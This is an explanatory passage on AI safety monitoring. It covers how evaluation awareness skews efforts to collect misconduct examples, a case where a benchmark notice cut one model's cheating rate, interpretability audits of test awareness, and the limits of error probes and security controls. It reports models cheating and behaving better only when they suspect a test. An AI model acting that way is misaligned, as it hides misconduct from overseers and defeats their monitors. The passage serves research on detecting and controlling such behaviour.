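Developers need examples of misconduct to measure how much of it a monitor catches, but models increasingly suspect a test when researchers try to collect such examples. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated runs, while more recent Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they more often recognised a test.

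Models can behave differently when they suspect a test. peralice added a line to one environment saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed (57% to 53%). If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, a developer will collect few examples of misconduct and may underestimate how often it happens in normal use. A probe trained on staged misconduct might also learn to recognise the staging.

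Researchers can look in a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Mythos 5.2 in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored the evidence. In 43% of transcripts, the internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. cheema notes that Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The readouts could help a developer decide which test results to trust, but awareness of a test is neither an error nor misconduct.

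Training a model on a monitor's output can also weaken the monitor, whether it is meant to detect errors or misconduct.

### What error monitors are still good for

Many harmful failures involve no misconduct. In the study by Basu and colleagues, for example, the model overlooked urgent cases, but nothing suggested that it was pursuing a forbidden aim. A missed emergency can be fatal whatever the reason for it, so a monitor that detected half of such mistakes would be useful even if it caught no deliberate wrongdoing.

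Asking a model whether it has made a mistake is unreliable, because its stated confidence often stays high after a wrong step. A probe on the model's hidden states could help, since it doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. If the probe is trained on errors that a person or a program has checked, instead of on the model's own verdicts, the labels can include errors the model misses. The hidden states may still lack the information needed to detect those errors.

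Misconduct needs its own monitors, with thresholds set on cases of misconduct. It also calls for limits on what the model can reach and for traditional security or network monitoring, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes as running alongside AI monitors. Järviniemi and colleagues consider it essential to secure test environments so that a model can't cause harm even if it tries. Such limits also protect against honest mistakes that no probe detects.
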